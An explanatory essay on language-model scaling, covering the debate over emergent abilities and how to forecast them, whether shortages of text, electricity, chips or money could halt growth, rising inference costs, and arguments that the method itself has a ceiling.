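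In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected examples of emergent abilities from several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Many of their examples used few-shot prompting, in which a user gives the model a few solved problems before a new one, and the model continues the pattern without further training.

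On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and LaMDA models until about 10²³. In another test, Word in Context, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the network design or the training method was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model of about the same size. Chinchilla also failed the test, but PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, beat chance without the suggested redesign.

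Wei and colleagues did not think an ability requires a particular size of model. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training text. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at about 68 billion, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

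These examples came partly from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. On dozens of them, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance. Wei and colleagues considered those tasks the best candidates for future emergence, and warned that risks could emerge in the same way.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of a point is roughly p¹⁰.

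| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Between the first row and the third, accuracy per token rises by less than a fifth, but the score rises more than fivefold. Weak models can also look completely incapable. A model that gets half of its tokens right would give a perfect answer only about once in a thousand tries, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions. The calculation assumes that an error on one token doesn't affect the others. Schaeffer and colleagues knew this was untrue, but their results for real models had a similar shape.

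They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, the improvement was gradual instead of sudden. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

They also looked at the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of these appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives a point if the model ranks the correct option first. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models. Among the roughly 88,000 combinations, some would show a jump by chance.

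Finally, the researchers created a jump on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to classify handwritten characters, and accuracy improved gradually with size. When they gave a point only if a network classified several characters in a row correctly, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

### How much does the scoring explain?

This is a convincing explanation of the arithmetic results, and Wei and colleagues had found some evidence for it. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that no one could tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

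Strict scoring is often the right choice. If a model gets one digit of an account number wrong, the payment goes to the wrong person or fails. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of measure depends on what counts as mastering the task as well as on the mathematics. A model that usually gets four digits out of five right has made progress on addition, but an accountant couldn't rely on its sums.

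A gradual measure helps with forecasting only if someone finds it before the ability appears. Finding one is easy for addition, because each problem has one correct answer and researchers can count the wrong digits. It is much harder for planning how to break into a computer network, because many different plans could succeed. After a model succeeds, researchers can look back for a quantity that had been rising all along, but they may have had no reason to pick it beforehand.

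In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out emergent abilities in language models, but argued that some reported examples were illusions. Schaeffer went further in comments to Stanford HAI, attributing apparent emergence solely to the programmers' choice of measure. Their experiments support the paper's more careful claim. In 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

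### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that remained when they changed the scoring. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's loss with its scores on twelve tests.

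On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese counterpart of each), models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. These abilities therefore had a clear starting point, but improved gradually from there.

Du and colleagues repeated the comparison for MMLU and its Chinese counterpart using the probability of the correct answer, which can change by any amount, and still found the starting point. They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better.

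The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but this can happen even if models get no better at choosing the right answer. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model that picks an option at random, giving it 70% and the others 10% each, scores 1.02 on average. Neither does better than chance. If models become less confident in their guesses as they grow, their Brier scores will improve smoothly towards 0.75. A smooth curve can therefore be misleading too, though this doesn't overturn the results for LaMDA, which came from other tasks.

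A later paper, *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), found something similar in small models trained to recall and continue sequences. Larger models acquired each ability after fewer training examples, but models of nearly all sizes acquired a given ability at about the same loss. That loss differed from one ability to another.

A developer can't use 2.2 as a general warning level, because the loss depends on the training text and on how that text is divided into tokens. Du and colleagues also found the threshold by training models that passed it. A forecaster who had only their 28 smaller models, each trained on no more than 500 billion tokens, would have seen four flat lines. Du and colleagues note that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

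### Predicting when an ability will appear

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict such a starting point using only models that had not reached it. They described a model's score on a task with this formula:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability begins, and A is how fast the score rises as the loss falls below E. Suppose B is 25%, E is 2.2 and A is 100 percentage points per unit of loss. A model with a loss of 2.3 would score 25%, and one with a loss of 2.0 would score 45%.

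Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and therefore in a weaker model. Using more examples made the shift larger. They measured the loss at which the ability appeared for different numbers of examples, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

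The researchers tested the method by fitting the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then comparing the curve's predictions with the performance of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

| Test | How far ahead the prediction worked (training compute) |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
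| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This is an advance, because ordinary testing of the small models gave no sign that the ability was coming. But a developer planning a model with ten times the compute of its last one would be outside the forecasting range for all four tests. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which covered an increase in compute of about 1,000 times but concerned an ability that smaller models already had.

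They also tried the method on a harder case, a programming benchmark called APPS. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved less than 0.2% of its problems. The method predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody had trained the larger model needed to test this forecast.

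It isn't clear why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change inside the network, or it may bring out an ability that the network already has. In the second case, a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability might pass after fine-tuning on only a few hundred examples, so ordinary testing would greatly understate the risk.

### Luck in training

All these studies compare models of different sizes or at different stages of training, but two models of the same size can also turn out differently, because training starts from random parameters and presents the text in a random order. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks hundreds of times at each size, changing only these random choices.

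In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others failing badly. The share of networks that succeeded rose with size.

Variation between training runs can produce a jump where the underlying change is gradual. Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size, 45% at the next and 60% at the one after that. The chance of success rises by the same amount each time, but the most common result switches from failure to success between the second and third sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size might see a jump at any of these sizes, or a success followed by a failure.

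Part of the change was abrupt. Successful networks first appeared when Zhao and colleagues increased the number of layers to three, or the number of attention heads in each layer to two, but they became the majority only at larger sizes. The smallest model that can learn an ability may therefore be much smaller than the one in which people first notice it.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in real language models. They replaced the last part of Qwen2.5 with random numbers and retrained it 80 times on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, the version with 500 million parameters sometimes learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and sometimes scored close to zero. The version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format every time. The smaller models' losses on the test questions also fell into separate groups, so strict scoring could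 not have caused the split. The split did not show up in their training losses, which formed a single smooth peak.

Averages can also hide differences between individual models. In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler shortcut. Most six-layer networks learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguished the two, but some learned the shortcut and scored 0%, so an average of 90% would not match any network's score.

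Nobody can afford to train a leading commercial model 80 times, so we don't know how much luck matters at that scale. In these experiments, it usually mattered less in larger models. Still, one large model's lack of an ability is only weak evidence that the next model trained at that size will lack it too.

### Three meanings of emergence

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "emergence" to mean a sharp rise in performance, an unforeseen ability or a new internal organisation. Any of these can occur without the others. Water boils abruptly, but at a predictable temperature. An ability can improve slowly for years and still surprise people because nobody tested for it.

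In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue for using "emergence" as scientists who study complex systems do. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without knowing the positions of individual molecules. Fluid behaviour is emergent because this simpler description works, whether or not the behaviour appears suddenly.

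By this standard, Krakauer and colleagues would look beyond a high test score for signs of a new organisation inside the network, such as compressed representations that improve its predictions, or a set of basic elements from which it builds others. They would also look for evidence that what it learned on one task helps with different ones. A rapid transition would count as one sign among several. They are especially cautious about trained systems because training adjusts every part of the network towards a goal, whereas water flows without anyone adjusting its molecules. In their view, most reported examples of emergence in language models are better described as learning.

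There is some early evidence of such reorganisation. Krakauer and colleagues cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image-recognition networks, in which the statistical pattern of the connections changed form at a particular point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several gradual measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time. The shift is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of strict scoring, but these two measures describe the text a model writes, so they are only indirect evidence of what changed inside it.

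### Can the claim be proved wrong?

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims about scaling. The weak claim is that loss falls along a power law as compute increases. Researchers could disprove this by training larger models and finding that the loss had stopped falling. The strong claim is that new abilities will unexpectedly appear as the loss falls.

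Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute the strong claim, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model gains nothing new, a supporter can say that the next one will. Defining emergent abilities as unpredictable makes this worse, because an ability that someone correctly predicted would not count as emergent. They also doubt that researchers know what to measure, because there is no established theory of which mental abilities an AI system has or how they develop.

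Critics are right that no failed test can disprove the general claim that more scale will bring new abilities, but the claim could still be true. It is like the claim that there is life elsewhere in the universe, which one discovery could confirm but no failed search could disprove. The opposite claim, that more scale will bring no new abilities, is much easier to refute. For example, after GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed at the Word in Context benchmark, someone might have said that more scale wouldn't help, but the larger PaLM model then succeeded.

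Evidence can count for or against more specific claims. The forecast for LLaMA 2 specifies a benchmark, a set of training data and a range of sizes, so a model with 500 billion parameters that still failed APPS would count against it. So far, forecasts this specific have covered only models a few times larger than existing ones, which is a problem for investors and governments.

### Which meaning matters to a regulator?

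A regulator should care most about unforeseen abilities. If developers could predict that a model above a certain size would be able to design a dangerous virus, the regulator could prepare, even if the ability appeared suddenly. If the ability developed gradually but nobody tested for it, people could be harmed before anyone noticed. A new internal organisation in a model would matter to a regulator mainly if researchers could detect it early enough to give a warning.

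The shape of the curve still affects how much time there is to react. Suppose an attack on a computer network has ten steps and does damage only if every step succeeds. The table for ten-token answers also applies here, so a model that improves from 80% to 95% on each step goes from completing about one attack in nine to completing three in five. Inspectors who count only completed attacks would get little warning, but they can see the danger earlier if they also score the separate steps.

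Developers can get further warning of new abilities by fine-tuning a model before testing it, and by testing several training runs if they can afford them. But someone has to choose the tests, and Wei and colleagues point out that nobody is likely to know the full range of tasks the models can do.

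## Could data, power, chips or money stop the growth in scale?

A forecast that an ability will appear in a larger model only matters if someone can build that model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of leading models grows about fivefold a year. Each increase takes more text, electricity, chips and money, and none of these can keep up with fivefold growth for long. But a shortage of any one of them doesn't necessarily end progress, because developers can change their methods, as they have done once already.

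### What does a lower loss cost?

Developers can reduce only the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum. With DeepMind's original exponents and the best split between parameters and tokens, this part falls roughly as C^(−0.154), where C is training compute. To halve it, a developer has to multiply compute by:

2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90

If compute grows fivefold a year, this halving takes about 2.8 years. The refitted exponents give a slightly lower factor of about 47, or 2.4 years. Each further halving multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, so with the original exponents two halvings take about 8,100 times the compute. For Chinchilla, the first halving would lower the predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.81, and the second only to 1.75.

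Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that with such low exponents, reaching scientific standards of reliability would take an impractical amount of resources. They compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples. Halving a simulation's error takes four times as many samples. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous to language models, halving the error takes 1,024 times the resources.

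The arithmetic is right, but the comparison treats loss as a measure of how often a model is wrong, which Coveney and Succi acknowledge is not entirely correct. A small fall in loss can let a model complete much longer tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. If it improves to 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, although the loss on each step has fallen by only 0.005.

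A developer also pays to train a model only once and can then sell it to any number of people. An extra $1 billion of training comes to $10 per user for a model with 100 million users, so a modest improvement may be worth the price.

### How much text is left?

The best-known estimate of the supply of text is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), which Epoch AI revised in 2024. The revision starts with Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues arrived at 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

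Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could, after removing duplicates, train on 10% to 40% of web text without making their models much worse. They also assumed that training on the same text several times could be as useful as having up to five times as much text. In their 2024 summary of the paper, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

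The largest datasets at the time had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in 2028. A large error in the estimated stock would move this date by only about a year, to about 2027 if the stock were 100 trillion tokens or about 2029 if it were 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues gave a wider range, 2026 to 2032, because they also allowed for uncertainty about the growth of datasets.

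They originally forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They had assumed that about half of it would have to come from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better, which made the estimated stock five times larger. The discovery that models can learn from repeated text multiplied it by another two to five.

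The date also depends on how much text developers use to train a model of a given size. Using five times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla's rule recommends would exhaust the stock of text in 2027, and using 100 times as many would have exhausted it in 2025.

The datasets that developers have disclosed since then are well below the stock. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 33 trillion tokens for its larger model. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives 17 trillion. The forecast assumed growth of 2.4 times a year, which would have taken datasets from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 58 trillion by 2026. The disclosed datasets have grown more slowly than that, though other companies may have larger ones that they haven't disclosed.

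DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate of the stock of text. A developer with 100 times DeepSeek's compute that kept the same balance between model size and text would need 330 trillion tokens, slightly more than the whole stock. If compute grows fivefold a year, that point is less than three years away.

By then, a well-balanced model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have only about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss, according to DeepMind's original formula. Developers could still make models larger without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off.

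### Can developers reuse text or make more of it?

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, but that the gains shrink quickly after that. With many more passes, the loss on unfamiliar text can rise, as *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains. This is overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that don't help it predict other text.

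Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a developer could gain from unlimited compute and a fixed amount of text. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web pages. With ordinary settings, too many passes or parameters made the loss rise. They solved this with weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorization. Their largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount. The loss then fell steadily with size:

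L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 3.60 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.47 for one with 1.4 billion, but no model trained this way could get below 3.43.

Kim and colleagues got below that limit by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each were enough. They estimated that larger groups of larger models could match what the ordinary method would achieve with 5.17 times as much text. Running a group of models for every answer takes a lot of computation, but they distilled eight models into one that kept 83% of the improvement from averaging.

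*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar benefit with 100 million tokens. The researchers chose their settings from small experiments, and the settings still worked with up to 12 times as much compute. This is good evidence that earlier methods wasted text. But DeepSeek's dataset is about 165,000 times larger than the one Kim and colleagues used, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

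Developers can also use a model to write new training text. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for Korean, a language with much less good training text than English. The developers generated 4.5 trillion of the model's 19.7 trillion training tokens, and synthetic text made up to 64% of the mix in the later phases of training.

The usefulness of synthetic text depends on how it is made. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models. With larger datasets, training reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model than when all of it was ordinary web text. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. Mixtures that included textbook-style passages written from scratch by a model showed signs of "model collapse", the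 deterioration that can occur when models are trained on other models' output. Rephrasing therefore makes human text go further, but developers still need it.

A developer could show that data was the limit by training two models with the same compute, one on new text and one on repeated text, and finding that the model trained on new text was clearly better. Outsiders could look for signs of a data shortage in company budgets. In 2024 the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expected spending on data to overtake spending on compute if data became the bottleneck.

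### Electricity and grid connections

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Suppose a $30,000 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity costs about $980, and a developer could pay twice that without much trouble. Getting enough power to one place is harder, because power stations and transmission lines often take longer to build than data centres.

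xAI trained its model Grok 4 on 200,000 chips in one data centre, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need 280 megawatts. If training compute grew fivefold a year and chips became 1.4 times as energy-efficient, the demand for power would grow about 3.6-fold. Three years later, the same kind of project would need 13 gigawatts, the output of about 13 large nuclear reactors. After five years it would need 160 gigawatts, about a third of the average electricity use of the United States.

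Growth at this rate would therefore have to slow within a few years. Developers can delay reaching the limit by building their own generators, dividing a training run among several sites or running it for longer. Coveney and Succi mention plans to build nuclear reactors beside data centres and to reopen old ones. These plans show that companies expect to need the power, but not that a shortage has already slowed training. Chips sitting idle for months while their owners wait for a grid connection would be much stronger evidence of a slowdown.

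### Chips and memory

A developer with enough power may still be unable to buy enough chips. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a new factory takes years to build. The chips also need large amounts of fast memory to hold a model's parameters. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes even at four bits each. That is enough to fill ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

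A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, because the program caches intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek redesigned its attention mechanism partly to shrink this cache. With a million tokens of context, the new model needs 10% of its predecessor's cache memory and 27% of its computation per token. A forecast based on the supply of memory chips in 2025 would have missed this saving.

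If chips were the limit, buyers would face rising prices and long waits for them even when they had power available. Companies might also ration access to their models to free chips for training. Unsold chips and falling prices would suggest that something else was the limit.

### Capital spending and revenue

Suppose a leading model costs $500 million to train and the number of operations chips do per dollar grows 1.4-fold each year. A developer that increased training compute fivefold each year would spend $23 billion on a model after three years and $290 billion after five. Few companies could afford even the smaller sum without a large income from AI.

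Data centres have to pay for themselves quickly because chips soon become outdated. A company that spends $100 billion on equipment with a useful life of five years has to recover $20 billion a year. If half of its revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, it needs $40 billion a year in sales to break even, before interest. If it increases its investment every year, its sales have to grow as well.

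Stanford's AI100 panel could not yet find AI's impact in companies' returns, which is a reason to doubt that spending can keep growing this fast. But investors sometimes accept losses for years, so a gap between spending and revenue doesn't prove that the money will soon run out. Stronger evidence would be companies cancelling orders while chips and power were available, or lenders charging AI companies much higher interest.

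### What developers scaled instead

By 2024 the gains from larger pre-training runs seemed to be slowing. Coveney and Succi's main example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, but it improved mainly in areas such as writing and empathy, and little in mathematics or science. Ord goes further, saying that pre-training had stalled. But one disappointing product can't show that the loss had stopped following its scaling law. OpenAI also had not given GPT-4.5 the reinforcement learning that helped its reasoning models with mathematics.

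Developers turned to that kind of reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the "age of scaling" lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that research now matters more. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him but finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

Ord compared the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute, using charts OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. OpenAI's next reasoning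 model, o3, fitted this pattern. Its score rose from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they were starting from so little. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total. Once it uses as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that level of reinforcement learning in July 2025.

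Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would need a million times as much compute to deliver a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For Grok 4, that would take five years of the world's electricity production. He therefore expected one more jump that needed little compute, after which developers would have to rely on using more compute at inference.

### Will the cost of running models slow progress?

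A company pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If a model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach a better answer, each answer costs about 30 times as much, and selling more answers doesn't lower the cost of each one.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), looked for this effect in results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord divided the agent's cost for a task of that length by the length to get an hourly rate, and compared it with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. At their lowest rates, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40. On the longest tasks it could complete, o3 cost $350 an hour. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

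Ord concludes that part of the growth in METR's time horizons comes from spending that companies can't keep increasing. He calls the evidence moderate, since the chart covered few models and METR had only estimated the prices for OpenAI's models. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), he expected some slowing that year, though not necessarily much, because reinforcement learning could still bring some gains. He also thought METR's time horizons might keep rising, partly because of higher spending on inference.

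Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that new abilities are often expensive at first but argues that they soon get cheaper, because smaller models learn from larger ones, models reason more concisely, and chips improve. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that abilities get very roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. It also considers Ord's figure for reinforcement learning uncertain, because the o1 charts had few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope in a separate study.

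These claims are compatible because Ord describes the newest abilities, whereas Epoch AI describes the price of an ability that already exists. If an agent can do a job but costs 100 times too much, Epoch AI's trend would make it affordable in two to three years. Laboratory progress could then continue, with its economic effects arriving later. Epoch AI notes that distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be less robust elsewhere, so the trend may overstate how fast prices fall.

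An agent's bill can also rise because it is doing larger jobs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, recommends measuring an agent's cost as a share of what a person would charge. If an agent costs $10 for a $1,000 job and its successor costs $100 for a $10,000 job, both cost a hundredth of what a person would charge. This objection is weaker against Ord's argument than against those based on total cost, because his hourly rates already adjust for task length.

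### How fast do methods improve?

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given performance. If it triples, the same chips can do the work of three times as many. Published estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. One is a factor of about 3, and another is about 6, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Estimates of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, range from a factor of 16 to 60.

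Suppose a new ability would take 1,000 times today's training compute with today's methods, but shortages stop the growth in compute after a 30-fold increase. Better methods would then have to make up the remaining factor of 33. The table shows how long that would take, counting only improvements made after the growth stops.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay |
|---|---|
| None | No end |
| 3 times | 3.2 years |
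| 6 times | 2.0 years |
| 16 times | 1.3 years |
| 50 times | 0.9 years |

The higher figures may not apply to new abilities. Catch-up progress includes distillation, which requires a stronger model to copy. Researchers may also find improvements more slowly if they have less compute for experiments, and improvements that save compute without saving text would help little in a data shortage. But even if we ignore catch-up progress, the range of 1 to 50 means the same shortage might delay the ability by less than a year or prevent it altogether.

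## Does the method itself have a ceiling?

Language models might stop improving because of the way they work, even if developers had unlimited text, chips and money. Several researchers have argued that such a ceiling exists, some using mathematics and others pointing to the mistakes models make. But every version of the argument depends on what counts as a language model, and developers have changed that several times.

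### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, made the simplest argument in talks in 2023. Each token that a language model writes has some chance, e, of leading the answer astray. If the errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance of a correct answer after n tokens is:

P = (1 − e)^n

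With a 1% error rate per step, a model completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

The formula is right for a system that can't go back and correct its mistakes. But MIRI notes that reasoning models can recognise some of their own mistakes and change strategy before they answer. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, so it would complete a 100-step task 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task 37% of the time.

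Success still falls exponentially in this example, but ten times more slowly. A reliable check on the finished work helps more. If software can test the result, as it can for many programs and mathematical proofs, a model with a 37% chance of success can try again. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 90% with five independent attempts and 99% with ten.

A model's attempts at a task are not independent. If it has misunderstood the task, it will tend to make the same mistake each time and overlook it when checking. It may also replace correct steps with wrong ones. LeCun's argument is therefore a good reason to expect trouble on long tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a company's strategy, but not proof of a general ceiling.

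### What can a network compute in one pass?

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, gives more rigorous results. *Hallucination Stations* (Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, 2025) starts from the fact that a transformer does a limited amount of computation on each prompt. Its attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so for long prompts the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. A theorem from the 1960s shows that for any such limit, some problems need more steps than the limit allows. The paper concludes that a model can't reliably solve these problems, and can't reliably check another system's answer when checking it takes too many steps.

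For example, about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes visit 20 cities and return to the start. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so it could not compare all the routes to find the shortest before naming the first city, even at one operation per route.

This limit applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning makes another pass for every token, so it can do more computation by writing more. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analysed the difference in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that split into parallel calculations, because it has a fixed number of layers. If it can write enough intermediate steps, it can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning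 that the computer's number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that suitable parameters exist, but this doesn't mean that training will find them.

A model can also write a program and run it. One method from 1962 finds the shortest route through n cities in about n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities that is roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. For 60 cities it is about 4 × 10²¹ steps, which is too many for a laptop whether a model or a human wrote the program.

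Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning removes the limit, because models write far too few tokens for the hardest problems. They are right that some problems will need more tokens than a model could realistically write. But Vishal Sikka told *Wired* in 2026 that components built around a language model can overcome the limitation, and most agents already have such components.

### Slow returns and false patterns

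Coveney and Succi's case against scaling depends heavily on the exponent. They take their exponents from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, where the exponent for compute is 0.05. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

However, this calculation includes halving the irreducible loss. For halving the reducible part alone, DeepMind's formula gives a factor of only about 90. Coveney and Succi also warn that pushing the loss too low can make a model's answers worse. This is a good reason not to treat falling loss as proof of success, but it also weakens their own inference that reliability improves slowly because loss falls slowly.

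They suggest that the exponents are low because a network can turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs in which extreme values are much more common. This helps the network learn complicated patterns, but they think it also makes its errors pile up. They call this a likely candidate, but the theories based on word statistics or network width explain low exponents without it.

Their other concern is that large datasets contain many meaningless correlations, a point they take from Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times. By chance, about 490 pairs of people will get identical sequences. With 2,000 people, about 1,950 pairs will.

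Most of these coincidences disappear with new data. If the first 1,000 people each tossed their coins ten more times, we would expect fewer than one pair to match on all 20 tosses. Researchers usually measure a model's loss on text left out of its training, where chance patterns don't help. That loss has kept falling with scale. A misleading pattern that also occurs in the test data is much harder to detect.

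### Uneven abilities

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example of such a pattern in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). In 2018 researchers described a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training images. More test images from the same source would not have exposed the problem.

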